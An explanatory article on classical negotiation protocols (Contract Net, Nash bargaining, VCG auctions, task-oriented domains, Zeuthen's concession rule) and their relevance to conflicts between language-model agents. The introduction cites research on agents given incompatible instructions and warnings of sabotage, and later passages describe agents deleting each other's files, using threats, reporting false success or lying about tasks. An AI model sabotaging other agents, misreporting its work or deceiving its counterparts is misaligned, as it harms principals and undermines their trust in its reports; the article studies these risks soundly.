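# What earlier agent negotiation protocols teach about conflicts between language-model agents

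## What is a negotiation protocol, and which conflicts can it settle?

A negotiation protocol is a set of public rules by which computer programs reach agreements with one another. The rules specify who may send which messages or make which moves, and when. Artificial-intelligence researchers began writing such protocols around 1980, at first for programs that divided up work inside a single system. In the Contract Net, an early design, a manager program announces a task, contractor programs bid for it and the manager awards it to one of them. Researchers later also studied programs that serve different people or firms, and so have no reason to help each other unless they benefit from it.

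Language-model agents have made the subject pressing again. A large language model is a neural network that has learned from huge amounts of text to produce more of it; a language-model agent is a program in which such a model chooses actions, uses tools and exchanges messages to pursue a task. These agents now work in shared codebases and markets, as Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) observes, and they can seriously disrupt each other's work. Anthropic's researchers put three agents running its model Claude into one software project with incompatible instructions. *When AI Agents Clash*, a trade-press account of the research, warns of sabotage and escalation.

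The word "agent" is older than language models. *Automated Negotiation* (Jennings, Faratin and colleagues, 2001) uses it for a self-contained computer system that acts flexibly and under its own control in some environment to meet the objectives its designers gave it. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Agents have to negotiate because they are autonomous. In ordinary software, when one component calls another, the second one runs. *Fetch.ai* (Wooldridge, Bagoly and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent cannot call another agent this way. It can only send a message that informs or requests, and the other agent may decline.

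### Protocol and strategy

Suppose Sana is selling a used bicycle to Tom by text message under the following protocol. They take turns, and each message names one price. Sana may repeat or lower her price but never raise it, and Tom may repeat or raise his but never lower it. The sale closes when one of them accepts the other's last price, and either may walk away. Sana opens at $200 and Tom at $120. She comes down to $180, he goes up to $140, she offers $160 and he accepts. Sana's opening price and her $20 reductions were her strategy, her private way of choosing among the moves the protocol allows. Under the same protocol, a more stubborn seller might have stayed at $180 until Tom accepted or walked away.

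Zlotkin and Rosenschein, in *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, compare a protocol to the rules for moving chess pieces and a strategy to the way a player decides on the next move. Their earlier paper, *Negotiation and Task Sharing Among Autonomous Agents in Cooperative Domains* (1989), defines a strategy more strictly, as a function from the history of the negotiation to the next offer, consistent with the protocol. A strategy in this sense specifies the next offer for every course the talks could have taken so far. This definition fits a conventional program, which has its responses built in before the talks begin, but it doesn't fit Sana well because she makes up her responses as she goes along.

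The distinction between protocol and strategy matters because different people control them. Rival companies can agree on a protocol, but each will write its own agent's strategy and keep it private. The protocol's designer can't choose those strategies, so they look for rules under which selfish strategies still produce tolerable results.

Rules also determine how much the parties can learn from each other. In a Dutch auction, the auctioneer calls out falling prices and silence counts as refusal, which is enough when price is the only issue. When there are several issues, the proposer can't tell from a bare refusal which terms to change. Jennings and colleagues describe two remedies. The recipient can critique the proposal, for example by accepting the price but objecting to the delivery date, or it can make a counter-proposal, from which the first agent has to infer what was wrong with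 its own. Some protocols also allow arguments, including promises of reward and threats.

### Three kinds of conflict

Agents get into difficulties with one another for different reasons, and a protocol helps with some much more than with others.

The mildest conflict is interference between agents whose goals are compatible. For example, two agents open the same file, one to add a search box and the other to correct the spelling, and whichever saves last wipes out the other's changes. Both principals could have had everything they asked for. Wooldridge and colleagues say that one activity "clobbers" another when it prevents the other from taking place, as when one agent uses up a resource that another had planned to use. Zlotkin and Rosenschein give the example of a husband and wife who each plan to drive to work but own only one car. Each plan would be best for someone living alone, but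 they can't carry out both. Under a joint plan, he could take a detour to drop her off and then drive on to his own work. Resolving interference mainly requires a schedule, and a simple rule about taking turns is often enough.

In a conflict of interest, at least one deal would leave both sides better off than no deal, but the two sides rank the possible deals differently. They may disagree over price, for example, or over how to divide work. Two agents whose task lists overlap can save effort by doing the duplicated tasks only once, but each would prefer that the other do them. Most classical bargaining theory is about this situation.

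Instructions can also be incompatible, meaning that no outcome satisfies both principals. In the standard example, which uses toy blocks, one agent's goal is to have the white block on top of the black one, and the other's is to have the black block on top of the white one. In software, one principal may want a program rewritten in a new language while another wants it kept in the old one.

Bargaining can still help somewhat here. Zlotkin and Rosenschein propose that the agents toss a coin to decide whose goal prevails, and negotiate over how to weight the coin. They also show that agents can cooperate up to a point before the toss. In one example, two agents disagree about where one block should go, but both want two other blocks swapped. Each agent's goal is worth 8 to it, but an agent working alone would spend 10 to achieve it, so neither has reason to try. Suppose they do the swap together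 at a cost of 2 each, then toss a fair coin, and the winner spends another 2 to put the disputed block where it wants. Each agent then has an expected gain of 1 (half of 8 − 2, less the 2 spent on the swap).

An agent has no reason to agree to a coin toss when things are already as it wants them, because it does better if the talks fail. For example, an agent instructed to keep a program in its old language gains nothing from a toss, unless the other agent can change the program anyway.

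The kind of conflict is not always obvious. Two instructions may contradict each other word for word even though the principals behind them would be happy with a third arrangement. Agents that treat the wording as final have incompatible instructions, but they may have only a conflict of interest if they can find out what the principals wanted. All three kinds can turn into destructive conflict, in which agents undo, block or damage one another's work and leave their principals worse off than an available alternative would.

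### Which deal?

The theory compares deals against the disagreement outcome, which is what each agent gets if they reach no deal. For example, suppose agents A and B run overnight computing jobs for different firms on a shared server. With no agreement, both start their jobs at once, the jobs slow each other down, and the night's work is worth $40 to A's principal and $20 to B's. Four deals are on offer, and the table shows their gains relative to these amounts.

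| Arrangement | Value to A | Value to B | A's gain | B's gain | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | $40 | $20 | 0 | 0 | – |
| A first, B gets the last hour | $100 | $30 | 60 | 10 | 600 |
| One switch at midnight | $80 | $70 | 40 | 50 | 2,000 |
| A switch every hour | $70 | $50 | 30 | 30 | 900 |
| B first, A gets the last hour | $30 | $130 | −10 | 110 | A refuses |

A deal is individually rational if it leaves no party worse off than the disagreement outcome. Putting B first fails this test because A would get $30 instead of the $40 it could get by refusing. A deal is Pareto-efficient if nobody can improve it for one party without making another worse off. The hourly switch fails this test because it wastes time on stopping and restarting jobs, and a single switch at midnight is better for both. The two tests are independent. Putting B first is Pareto-efficient and has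 the highest total value of the four, $160, but A has no reason to agree to it.

Two deals pass both tests, and A and B disagree about which is better. The usual way to choose between them comes from *The Bargaining Problem*, by the mathematician John Nash (1950). It sets the value of no cooperation at zero for each side and picks the deal that maximises the product of the two gains, now called the Nash product. In the table, that deal is the midnight switch. The product is zero if either side gains nothing, so the method favours deals in which both sides gain substantially, though not necessarily equally.

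Nash showed, in Zlotkin and Rosenschein's summary, that maximising the product is the only solution that meets five conditions. The deal must be individually rational and Pareto-efficient. If the situation is symmetrical, the two sides must do equally well. The choice must not change if one side switches its units from dollars to cents. Finally, removing deals that the parties would not have chosen must not change the choice. Because the units don't matter, the two sides' gains cannot be compared. In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack barter small possessions, and in the solution Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. This does not mean that Bill did better, because each man's scale is arbitrary.

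The answer changes if the agents can use money. B could pay A $60 to go first, which leaves A with $90 and B with $70, each $50 better off than with no deal. The product of their gains rises to 2,500. If the agents' goals contradict each other and no payment is possible, the product rule always yields a fair coin toss, however much more one side cares. Zlotkin and Rosenschein concede that this is fair but inefficient, because the total would be higher if the side with more to gain won.

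This calculation depends on the disagreement outcome, which is easy to choose wrongly. If an agent compares a deal with what it could achieve alone, many sensible deals look like losses. For example, when three agents need a resource that only two can use at a time, one has to wait and does worse than it would alone. Zlotkin and Rosenschein therefore also measure deals against the most that an agent would give up to achieve its goal, so it can be rational for an agent to accept a deal that leaves it somewhat worse off than it would be alone.

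A more serious difficulty is that one agent may be able to alter the other's disagreement outcome. Nash's 1950 paper was restricted to the simpler case in which neither side can affect the other's well-being without consent, and a shared server doesn't meet that condition. Suppose A can delete B's stored results and credibly threatens to do so if the talks fail, so that no deal would now leave B at −$100. B's gain from the midnight switch becomes 170, and the product 6,800. B's gain from letting A go first becomes 130, and the product 7,800. The threat alone moves the solution to the deal A likes best. Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extended the theory to situations in which threats play a role, so it is the paper that applies to agents that can overwrite files or stop one another's processes.

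### What a protocol presupposes

None of this arithmetic has any force unless four things are true of the agents.

Both agents must recognise the same rules for what counts as an offer, whose turn it is and which message closes the deal. For example, two programs from different companies may well disagree about whether "that should be fine" was an acceptance.

Negotiating agents must be able to value outcomes. Nash assumed bargainers who can accurately compare their desires for various things, and a program can do this only if it has information about its principal's preferences. Jennings and colleagues doubted that providing this would be easy, because people find it extremely hard to state their preferences consistently. It is simple enough when the goal is to buy a particular CD as cheaply as possible, but difficult when a purchase involves several issues. Wooldridge and colleagues give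 the example of a trip from London to Delhi, where a human assistant would see at once that saving £10 is not worth a nine-hour stopover in Moscow, but no traveller could list every such judgement in advance.

Negotiating agents must have authority to concede. An agent that may not give anything up can only repeat its first offer. Even the coin toss requires a principal who has accepted that they might lose. In 2001 Jennings and colleagues found virtually no work on how a user could instruct an agent to negotiate, including how far it might go on its own. They thought users would not delegate such decisions until they were sure the agent would stay within its mandate.

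Something must also hold the agents to what they agree. If A's job is nearly finished at midnight, A's principal gains by letting it run on. Zlotkin and Rosenschein assume that designers build their agents to keep public commitments, and that someone can monitor performance and, if necessary, enforce it. In their 1989 paper, they examine at length how agents might lie about the tasks they have, but they rule out from the start that an agent might promise to do a task and then not do it. This is a reasonable way to begin a theory, but it means that the proofs cover only agents that bargain within the rules, and not an agent that signs the agreement and then deletes the files.

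How well an agent meets these conditions depends on how its designers built it. The agents of the classical literature were mostly symbolic. Programmers wrote their rules by hand and gave them explicit beliefs, goals and plans, often with a number for the value of each outcome. Such an agent can easily read a message in a fixed format, but it has no information about stopovers in Moscow unless somebody has entered it. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) describes language-model agents as drawing their behaviour from what the model absorbed in training, along with prompts, memory and tools, and as coordinating in natural language, which is flexible but ambiguous. These agents infer preferences from instructions, and Wooldridge and colleagues think this does much to solve the problem of the traveller to Delhi. However, neither the preferences nor the strategy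 is written down anywhere that a principal could check, and because a model produces its text partly by chance, the same history of offers may lead to a different reply the next time.

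## How does the Contract Net assign tasks, and where does it fail?

Most of these conditions hold automatically when one team writes all the programs, and the Contract Net began in such a setting. In *The Contract Net Protocol*, Smith (1980) wanted many processors on a network to work together on one problem, such as building a map of vehicle traffic from scattered sensors. The processors had a common goal and message format, but no shared memory or central controller, and none had enough information to solve the problem alone. A processor with work to give out had to find the idle processor best suited to do it, which Smith called the connection problem.

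An older system also used bidding to assign tasks, but its requests for bids specified only which process to run and how much memory it needed, and each bid gave only the amount of memory a machine had free. Smith's Contract Net protocol lets programs describe tasks and bidders in whatever terms matter for the job.

### From announcement to report

A program that has a task to assign acts as the task's manager and broadcasts a task announcement. The announcement briefly describes the task so that other programs can compare it with the other tasks available. It also gives the conditions a bidder must meet (the eligibility specification), the information a bid must contain (the bid specification) and the time bidding closes.

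Smith demonstrated the protocol in a simulation of the traffic-mapping network. Nodes with plenty of computing power but no sensors needed data from nodes with sensors but little computing power. Node 25, one of the powerful processors, announced a "signal task" and gave its own position. Only nodes in area A with a sensor could bid, and each bid had to give the bidder's position and the name and type of all its sensors. Node 42 bid with three sensors, S1, S2 and T1. Node 25 sent node 42 an award telling it to use S1 and S2, which made node 42 a contractor for the task.

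A contractor can send interim reports while it works, and it sends a final report with the results when it finishes. It may also split its task, announce the parts and award them to others, becoming the manager of those subcontracts. No program is permanently a manager or a contractor, and one program may be both at once. If one part of a job depends on another, the manager announces the dependent part only after the other is finished. A manager can also cancel a contract, which ends all the subcontracts under it.

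A manager can award a task as soon as it receives a satisfactory bid, without waiting for the deadline. If it has already identified which program should do the job, it can skip the bidding and send that program a directed award, which the program either accepts or refuses with a reason.

### Why Smith called it negotiation

Smith called the 1980 protocol negotiation because both sides choose. A contractor decides which tasks to bid for, and a manager decides which bids to accept. Each uses information from the other but applies its own criteria, and no central authority takes part. The protocol has no prices or counter-offers, so Nash's bargaining problem doesn't arise.

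In the simulation, sensor nodes and managers used different criteria, and neither side needed information about how the other chose. A sensor node ranked announcements by the manager's distance, since a nearer manager reduced the risk of communication problems. It held back its bid until just before the nearest manager's deadline, in case an announcement arrived from a closer one. The managers needed contractors spread across the area with a good mix of sensors, so each chose a set of bidders that worked well together.

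In *Negotiation as a Metaphor for Distributed Problem Solving* (1981), Davis and Smith explicitly limited their interest to "cooperative behavior between willing entities", as opposed to enforcing a compromise between entities that might be incompatible. The Contract Net is therefore mainly a remedy for interference. It stops programs from duplicating each other's work, because a manager gives each piece of work to a particular contractor. However, an award doesn't reserve the files or machines that the contractor will use, so two contractors with different tasks can still get in each other's way. Smith thought the protocol best suited to problems that break down into large and fairly independent parts.

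### Short-sighted awards

Even when the agents are willing, a series of individually sensible awards can produce a bad overall assignment. Suppose a manager has two tasks, and agents A and B can each take only one. Their costs are as follows.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 2 | 3 |
| Agent B | 3 | 9 |

The manager announces task 1 first. A bids 2, B bids 3, and A wins. A is now busy, so B is the only bidder for task 2 and wins it with a bid of 9. The winning bids total 11. If B had done task 1 and A had done task 2, the total would have been 6.

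The manager picked the lowest bid both times, but it mistakenly used up A on a task that B could have done at almost the same cost. It could not have seen this from A's bid of 2. Announcing task 2 first would have produced the best assignment, but the manager could know that only if it already knew the costs. In practice, tasks also arrive at different times and from different managers. The problem in this example arises because A can do only one task. If A could do both at the same costs, it would win both, and the total of 5 would be the lowest possible.

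One fix is to let agents trade tasks after the first assignment. Sandholm (1993) built a system that does this, TRACONET, for delivery companies whose areas overlapped. Smith had left users to decide how their programs should rank tasks and bids. Sandholm supplied a general rule based on marginal cost, the change in an agent's total costs when it adds or removes a task. Each dispatch centre first plans routes for its own deliveries. Its agent then picks a delivery, estimates how much the centre would save by not making it, and announces that amount as the most it will pay another company to take the delivery. The other agents estimate how much the delivery would add to their own route costs, and they bid that amount if it is below the maximum. A delivery changes hands when another company can make it for less, and the payment leaves both companies better off.

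Sandholm tried this with a week of real delivery data from five Finnish centres owned by two companies. Trading cut total transport costs by 17% in one example run. Finding the best starting routes would have taken far too long, so they came from an approximate method. The 17% therefore measures the improvement over those routes, not how close the result came to the best possible.

Trading one task at a time often isn't enough. Suppose a company's truck is taking two parcels to a distant town. The company would save only 5 by giving up either parcel, because the truck would still have to go, but 100 by giving up both. Another company could add one parcel to its route for 30 or both for 35. If the first company announces the parcels separately, nobody bids. If it announces them as a bundle, both companies gain at any price between 35 and 100. TRACONET used rules of thumb to choose which deliveries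 to bundle, such as checking whether including the next stop on the same route would add enough to the saving.

A and B can both gain by swapping tasks. If A takes task 2 and B takes task 1, A's cost rises by 1 and B's falls by 6. B can pay A 3.5 to agree, which leaves each of them 2.5 better off. Neither has room for a second task, so bundling doesn't help them, and they have to make both moves in one contract.

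### When trading is certain to reach the best assignment

Sandholm later proved that agents will always eventually reach the best assignment if their contracts can combine bundles, swaps and any number of parties. Endriss, Maudet and colleagues (2006), in *Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources*, restated the result for resources in general. In their version, a finite number of agents hold a finite number of indivisible items, and each item belongs to exactly one agent. Every agent assigns a number, its utility, to each bundle of items it might hold. A deal can move any number of items among any number of agents, and it can include payments that add up to zero. Agents accept only individually rational deals, which here means that everyone whose bundle changes must end up better off after the payments. Every sequence of such deals then ends in an allocation with the highest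 possible total utility.

The main step of the proof is to show that a deal is individually rational exactly when it raises total utility. If everyone involved gains after the payments, total utility must have risen, because the payments cancel out. Conversely, if a deal raises total utility, the agents can compensate anyone who loses by it and divide what remains equally. The payment of 3.5 in the swap comes from this rule. The swap saves 5, so each agent's share is 2.5, and A also needs 1 to cover its extra cost.

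Every deal therefore raises the total, so the agents can never return to an earlier allocation. Since the number of allocations is finite, trading must eventually stop. It can't stop below the maximum, because a deal that moved straight from the current allocation to the best one would still raise the total, and every agent would accept it.

The theorem means that early deals can't stop the agents from reaching an optimal allocation, whatever order they make them in. Endriss and colleagues admit that this may look almost trivial, since a single deal of unlimited size could take the agents directly to such an allocation. But finding that deal is hard, because ten agents can divide twenty items in 100 billion billion ways and the theorem doesn't provide a way to search them. Agents that run out of time still benefit from the deals they have made, because every deal is an improvement.

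Simpler deals would be easier to find, but they can leave the agents stuck with an allocation that a larger deal would improve. The lecture slides *Multiagent Systems* (Endriss, 2006) give an example with a chair and a table, both owned by Ann. She values the chair alone at 2, the table alone at 3 and the pair at 7. Bob values either item alone at 3 and the pair at 8. The pair should go to Bob, but no sale of a single item would benefit them both. Ann would lose 4 by giving up the chair or 5 by giving up the table, and Bob would gain only 3 from either one. If they trade both items together, Bob can pay Ann 7.5 and they both gain.

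Endriss and colleagues show that for almost any deal, however many agents and items it involves, there are preferences and a starting allocation from which the agents can reach the best allocation only by making that exact deal. The only exceptions are deals that split into separate deals between different groups of agents. They construct each case by choosing utilities that make the allocation after the deal the best and the allocation before it the second best, so no other deal is an improvement. A protocol that limits the size or shape of deals will therefore fail in some cases, even if the agents have unlimited time.

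One-item deals are enough if utilities are additive, meaning that the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its items. Agents can then pass each item separately to whoever values it most. Ann's utilities are not additive, because she values the pair at more than the two items separately. Additivity also fails for delivery routes, where the cost of one stop depends on the others, and for agents with limited capacity.

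Endriss points out that agents may also need unlimited money to complete a negotiation. Without any, they can't be sure of reaching the highest total utility, though they can still reach a Pareto-efficient allocation if they are willing to accept deals that leave them no worse off. They may also need more complicated deals. In one of Endriss's examples, three agents each hold an item worth 6 to them and want an item worth 7 that another of them holds. If any two swap, one gets an item worth only 4 to it, so all three have to exchange at once. With money, they could reach the same allocation by selling one item at a time.

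The theorem also assumes that an agent's utility depends only on what it holds itself. It therefore doesn't cover cases in a shared workspace where one agent is worse off because of what another does with its own share, for example when one agent uses its server access to slow down everyone else's jobs.

### Open bids and message load

An agent often has to decide whether to bid again before it knows if its earlier bids have won. In Smith's protocol, bids are binding and only idle nodes may bid, but an idle node can bid again while waiting for an answer. It may then win several contracts at once and have to carry them out in the order they arrived while other nodes stand idle. Smith considered letting nodes refuse awards, but this would have required at least one more message for every contract. Allowing only one open bid at a time would have kept nodes idle until the deadline, even when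 their bids lost. He chose to allow multiple awards as the lesser problem, but called the choice tentative.

Open bids cause more trouble when agents compete on price. Suppose a haulier's agent has bid to carry a load to a town and then receives an announcement for a parcel going to the same place. The parcel will add 10 to the haulier's costs if the first bid wins and 80 if it loses. Sandholm calls a bid of 10 opportunistic, because the agent will lose money if the load goes elsewhere. A bid of 80 is safe, but another company may well undercut it. In general, the opportunistic price is the lowest marginal cost over all the combinations of open bids that might win, and the safe price is the highest. Ten open bids can produce 1,024 combinations, so TRACONET estimated costs as if none of the open bids would win.

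Sandholm also added a message to notify bidders when they have lost, so that they know sooner which commitments they still have. He then compared letting agents have several announcements and bids open at once with limiting each agent to one of each. Agents without the limit reduced their costs in fewer rounds of negotiation, but sometimes had to honour contracts that lost money. Under the limit, an agent's costs never rose, but it needed more rounds.

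Schillo, Fischer and Kray (2001) describe the same dilemma in *The eager bidder problem*. If an agent reserves resources when it bids, it may lose the contract after needlessly keeping them from other tasks, but if it waits until it wins, it may have promised more than it can do. They compared several ways of handling this and concluded that none was best in every setting. Some later versions of the protocol let an agent leave a contract if it pays a penalty agreed in advance.

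The protocol can also overload a network with messages, since every announcement may go to every node and draw many replies. The eligibility and bid specifications reduce this load by discouraging hopeless bids and keeping the others short. When most nodes are busy, few can take an announced task, so Smith let idle nodes advertise themselves, and a manager with a suitable task can respond with a directed award. A manager that gets no bids can ask nodes to reply at once if they are busy, are ineligible or rank other tasks higher. It can use the replies to decide whether to wait or relax its eligibility requirements.

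TRACONET still became congested. The more bids an agent had open, the longer it took to check whether it could handle another delivery, and meanwhile more announcements arrived. Sandholm solved this by having agents ignore announcements older than a certain limit. They lost little by doing so, because those negotiations would probably have ended before a bid arrived. In much larger systems, excess messages and simultaneous awards reduce performance. *Adaptive Manager-side Control Policy in Contract Net Protocol for Massively Multi-Agent Systems* (Sugawara, Kurihara and colleagues) proposes that managers in these systems restrict their announcements and vary how they choose among bidders.

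### Failed contractors and false bids

The manager tracks which contractor has each task, so if a contractor crashes before finishing, the manager can detect the failure, announce the task again and award it to another node. Nodes also record their recently completed contracts, which helps the system recover if a manager fails. No single node is essential, and Smith counted this among the main advantages of distributing control.

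These measures don't deal with a contractor that finishes the job badly. In Smith's system, the manager by default added a report's contents to the results. Users could write their own procedure for handling reports, and any quality check had to be part of it. This was reasonable for programs that one team had written for a single purpose, but it gives little protection against a contractor that reports success when it has failed.

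A manager also can't tell whether a bid is honest. Once A has taken task 1, B is the only bidder for task 2. If the manager pays what the winner asks, B can ask for 20 even though its cost is 9. TRACONET discouraged bids below cost, since bids were binding and such a bid could win work at a loss. It did much less to discourage bids that were too high. In Sandholm's test, the price was halfway between the manager's announced maximum and the winning bid. Suppose a manager would save 100 by giving up a delivery and a contractor could make it for 60. If both report these figures honestly, the price is 80 and each gains 20. If the contractor says its cost is 90, the price rises to 95, and it gains 35 while the manager gains 5. The manager can also misreport, by announcing a maximum of 70. If the contractor bids 90 and the manager's maximum is 70, there is no deal, and they lose a joint gain of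 40.

The convergence theorem doesn't remove this difficulty, because it assumes that agents make every deal that would benefit them all. Endriss and colleagues warn that this may not happen when utilities are private, since agents may understate their interest to get better terms. A manager choosing among several contractors can remove the incentive to overstate costs by using a payment rule in which the winner's price doesn't depend on its own bid.

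## How did bargaining and auction protocols handle self-interested agents?

A team that writes every agent in a system can make them all bid honestly. Rival companies each write their own agents, so they can only agree on the rules. Rosenschein and Zlotkin's book *Rules of Encounter* (1994) is about how to choose those rules. In *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains*, Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996) imagine the companies' representatives meeting to agree on a protocol. The representatives learn what each proposed protocol guarantees, for example that its deals are Pareto-efficient or that an agent can't profit from deception. They then pick one, and each company builds its own agents.

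Stability matters most here. A set of strategies is stable if no designer can do better by changing their own agent's strategy while the others keep theirs. Rosenschein and Zlotkin looked for protocols whose stable strategies are also simple and honest, so that companies don't have to spend money outguessing each other.

One of their examples is a telephone that collects bids from long-distance carriers whenever its owner dials a number. MCI can carry the call for 18 cents a minute, AT&T for 20 and Sprint for 23. If the phone picks the lowest bid and pays that price, MCI has a reason to bid more than 18. If MCI guesses that nobody else will go below 22, it may bid 21 and lose the call to AT&T, even though MCI could have carried it for less. The carriers will also pay programmers to predict each other's bids, which doesn't help callers.

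Under a second rule, the phone still picks the lowest bid but pays the second-lowest. MCI bids 18 cents, wins and receives 20. Bidding higher wouldn't raise its payment and might lose it the call. If it bid 1 cent and another carrier bid 10, it would have to carry the call at a loss. The caller pays 20 cents instead of 18, which Rosenschein and Zlotkin describe as a small premium for honest bidding. Under the first rule, though, MCI had no reason to bid 18, so the caller could not have counted on that price.

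### Second-price auctions and the VCG mechanism

In 1961, the economist William Vickrey analysed sales in which each bidder submits a sealed bid and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose three bidders value an item at 40, 65 and 90. If they all bid their true values, the bidder who values it at 90 gets it for 65 and gains 25.

To see why honesty is a best choice for any bidder, let *h* be the highest of the other bids. If the item is worth more than *h* to the bidder, an honest bid wins at a price of *h*. Any other winning bid leads to the same price, and a losing bid gives up the gain. If the item is worth less than *h*, the bidder can win only by paying more than it is worth, and an honest bid avoids this. For example, the bidder who values the item at 65 could win by bidding 95, but would pay 90 and lose 25. This mechanism is called strategy-proof because reporting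 one's true preferences is a best choice whatever the others do.

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism extends the idea to almost any group decision. Each agent reports how much every possible outcome is worth to it, and the mechanism picks the outcome with the highest total. It then charges each agent for the harm it does to the others, which is the total value they would have had without it minus the total they have now. In the auction above, the others would have had 65 without the winner and now have nothing, so the winner pays 65. If the seller has two identical items and each bidder wants one, the bidders at 90 and 65 both win. Each pays 40, because without either of them, the bidder who values an item at 40 would have won one.

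The proof that honesty is an agent's best strategy is short here too. After the payment, an agent is left with its own value for the chosen outcome, plus the others' reported value for it, minus what the others would have had without the agent. The agent's report can't affect the last amount, so the agent does best when the mechanism maximises its true value plus the others' reports. The mechanism does this if the agent tells the truth.

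Ephrati and Rosenschein used a version of this, the Clarke tax, to let agents choose a joint plan by a kind of vote rather than negotiation. Zlotkin and Rosenschein point out that the payments have to leave the group and are wasted. Suppose three agents vote on whether to upgrade a shared server. The upgrade would be worth 50 to A but cost B 30 and C 10. The total is positive, so the upgrade goes ahead, and A pays 40 for the harm to the others. If B and C received that money as compensation, B could gain by claiming a loss of 39, which would raise A's payment to 49.

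Strategy-proofness also protects only against agents that act alone. Suppose a seller has two different items. One bidder offers 90 for the pair and nothing for either item alone, another values the first item at 65, and a third values the second at 40. The two small bidders win, since 105 is more than 90, and under the VCG rule they pay 50 and 25. If they secretly agree to bid 90 each, they still win but pay nothing. According to the bids, removing either one would leave the other bidders' total value at 90, so neither appears to do any harm. One agent bidding under two names could do the same.

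### Hidden and invented letters

An auction needs money and an operator whom the bidders trust. Agents that only want to divide their work may have neither, so they must negotiate with each other. Whether they can gain by lying depends on the kind of work, which Rosenschein and Zlotkin sort into three increasingly general domains.

In a task-oriented domain, each agent has a list of jobs, any agent can do any job, and agents never get in each other's way. They negotiate only over who does what. In a state-oriented domain, an agent's goal is a condition it wants the world to be in, such as a white block on top of a black one. Actions have side effects, so one agent can help or hinder another without meaning to. In a worth-oriented domain, an agent also puts a value on every state, so it can settle for one that gives it only part of what it wanted. The strongest results about honesty apply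 only to task-oriented domains, so they don't cover two agents that edit the same files, where one agent's changes can break the other's.

Rosenschein and Zlotkin's main example of such a domain is postal delivery. Endriss (2006), in *Bilateral Negotiation*, gives a small version. Ann and Bob start from the post office, and both have letters for the same two addresses, here called the mill (2 km away) and the school (1 km away in another direction). Alone, each would walk 6 km to visit both and return. If they take one address each, the one who goes to the mill walks 4 km and saves 2, and the one who goes to the school walks 2 km and saves 4. The product of their savings, called the Nash product, is 8 whoever goes where, so they toss a coin, and each saves 3 km on average.

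Suppose the mailbags are closed and Bob hides his letter for the school. He appears to have only a 4 km walk to the mill, so sending him there would seem to save him nothing. The only deal that seems to benefit them both is for Ann to go to the mill and Bob to the school. Bob is then certain to save 4 km, and he delivers the hidden letter at the school.

Bob can get the same result by inventing a letter for a farm 3 km beyond the school. Ann won't agree to go that way, because the round trip would be 8 km and she would walk only 6 km if she worked alone. She goes to the mill, and Bob walks to the school and turns back.

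Rosenschein and Zlotkin's remedy is the all-or-nothing deal, in which the agents toss a weighted coin to decide which of them does all the work. They choose the weights that maximise the Nash product. The table shows how many kilometres Bob really saves, on average, under each rule.

| What Bob declares | Each takes an address | All-or-nothing coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| His real letters | 3 | 3 |
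| No letter for the school | 4 | 2.67 |
| An extra letter for the farm | 4 | 1.5 |

When Bob hides the school letter, his declared work is lighter than Ann's, and he has only a one-in-three chance of having to do everything. But if the toss sends Ann instead, he still has to walk to the school with the hidden letter. When he invents the farm letter, he appears to have 12 km of work, and the product rule gives him a three-in-four chance of doing it all. The other quarter of the time, Ann does the round and asks him for the farm letter, which doesn't exist.

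These results hold more widely. Under all-or-nothing deals, an agent never gains by hiding tasks in any task-oriented domain where doing two sets of tasks together takes no more work than doing them separately. Inventing a task can sometimes benefit an agent, but the other agent may discover the lie, so a large enough penalty will deter it. Bob could also write a junk letter on the spot so that he has something to hand over. Zlotkin and Rosenschein found that such decoys can often benefit an agent even if it doesn't fully know the other's tasks.

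They also proved that no type of lie benefits an agent under all-or-nothing deals if the domain is concave, meaning that a task never adds more work to a longer list than to a shorter one. Agents that share the work of database queries meet this condition. Postal workers generally don't, because an address that is on the way during a short round may need a special trip during a longer one.

The all-or-nothing rule has a drawback that the model does not account for. One worker does the whole round while the other stays at the post office, which is acceptable only if a worker can carry any number of letters and nobody minds when they arrive. Rosenschein and Zlotkin also acknowledged that lying is harder to prevent when agents' actions have side effects.

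### Who should concede?

Rosenschein and Zlotkin also described how agents could haggle their way to the deal with the highest Nash product instead of jumping straight to it. Endriss (2006) sets out the rules of their monotonic concession protocol in *Monotonic Concession Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation*. In each round, both agents make an offer at the same time. After the first round, each agent can either repeat its last offer or make one that is better for the other agent. They reach a deal as soon as one offers the other at least as much as the other is asking for. If both do, they toss a coin to choose between the offers. If neither concedes in a round, the talks fail and each agent gets its disagreement outcome, which the protocol sets at 0.

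The protocol leaves open which agent should concede. In 1930, the Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen had proposed that it should be the one less willing to risk a breakdown. He measured this willingness, usually called an agent's risk, as follows:

risk = (value of own offer − value of the other's offer) ÷ value of own offer

Suppose agent 1 values its own offer at 10 and agent 2's at 4, while agent 2 values its own offer at 8 and agent 1's at 2. Agent 1's risk is (10 − 4) ÷ 10 = 0.6, and agent 2's is (8 − 2) ÷ 8 = 0.75. Agent 1 has the lower risk, so it concedes.

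John Harsanyi justified the formula in 1956. If agent 1 accepts agent 2's offer, it gets 4 for certain. If it holds out, it gets 10 if agent 2 gives in and nothing if the talks fail. Holding out is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of failure is below 60%. Agent 2 can tolerate up to a 75% chance of failure, so it is in the stronger position.

Comparing Nash products gives the same result. Agent 1's offer has a product of 10 × 2 = 20 and agent 2's has a product of 4 × 8 = 32, so agent 1 concedes because its offer has the lower product. The two tests always agree because the risk comparison can be rearranged into the product comparison. Here, agent 1 has the lower risk because 4/10 > 2/8, and multiplying both sides by 10 and by 8 gives 4 × 8 > 2 × 10.

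Under Zeuthen's strategy, agent 1 concedes just enough to make agent 2 concede next. An offer worth 9 to agent 1 and 4 to agent 2 would be enough, because the product of those values, 36, is higher than the product for agent 2's current offer. Harsanyi showed that two agents who both follow this strategy will reach the deal with the highest product.

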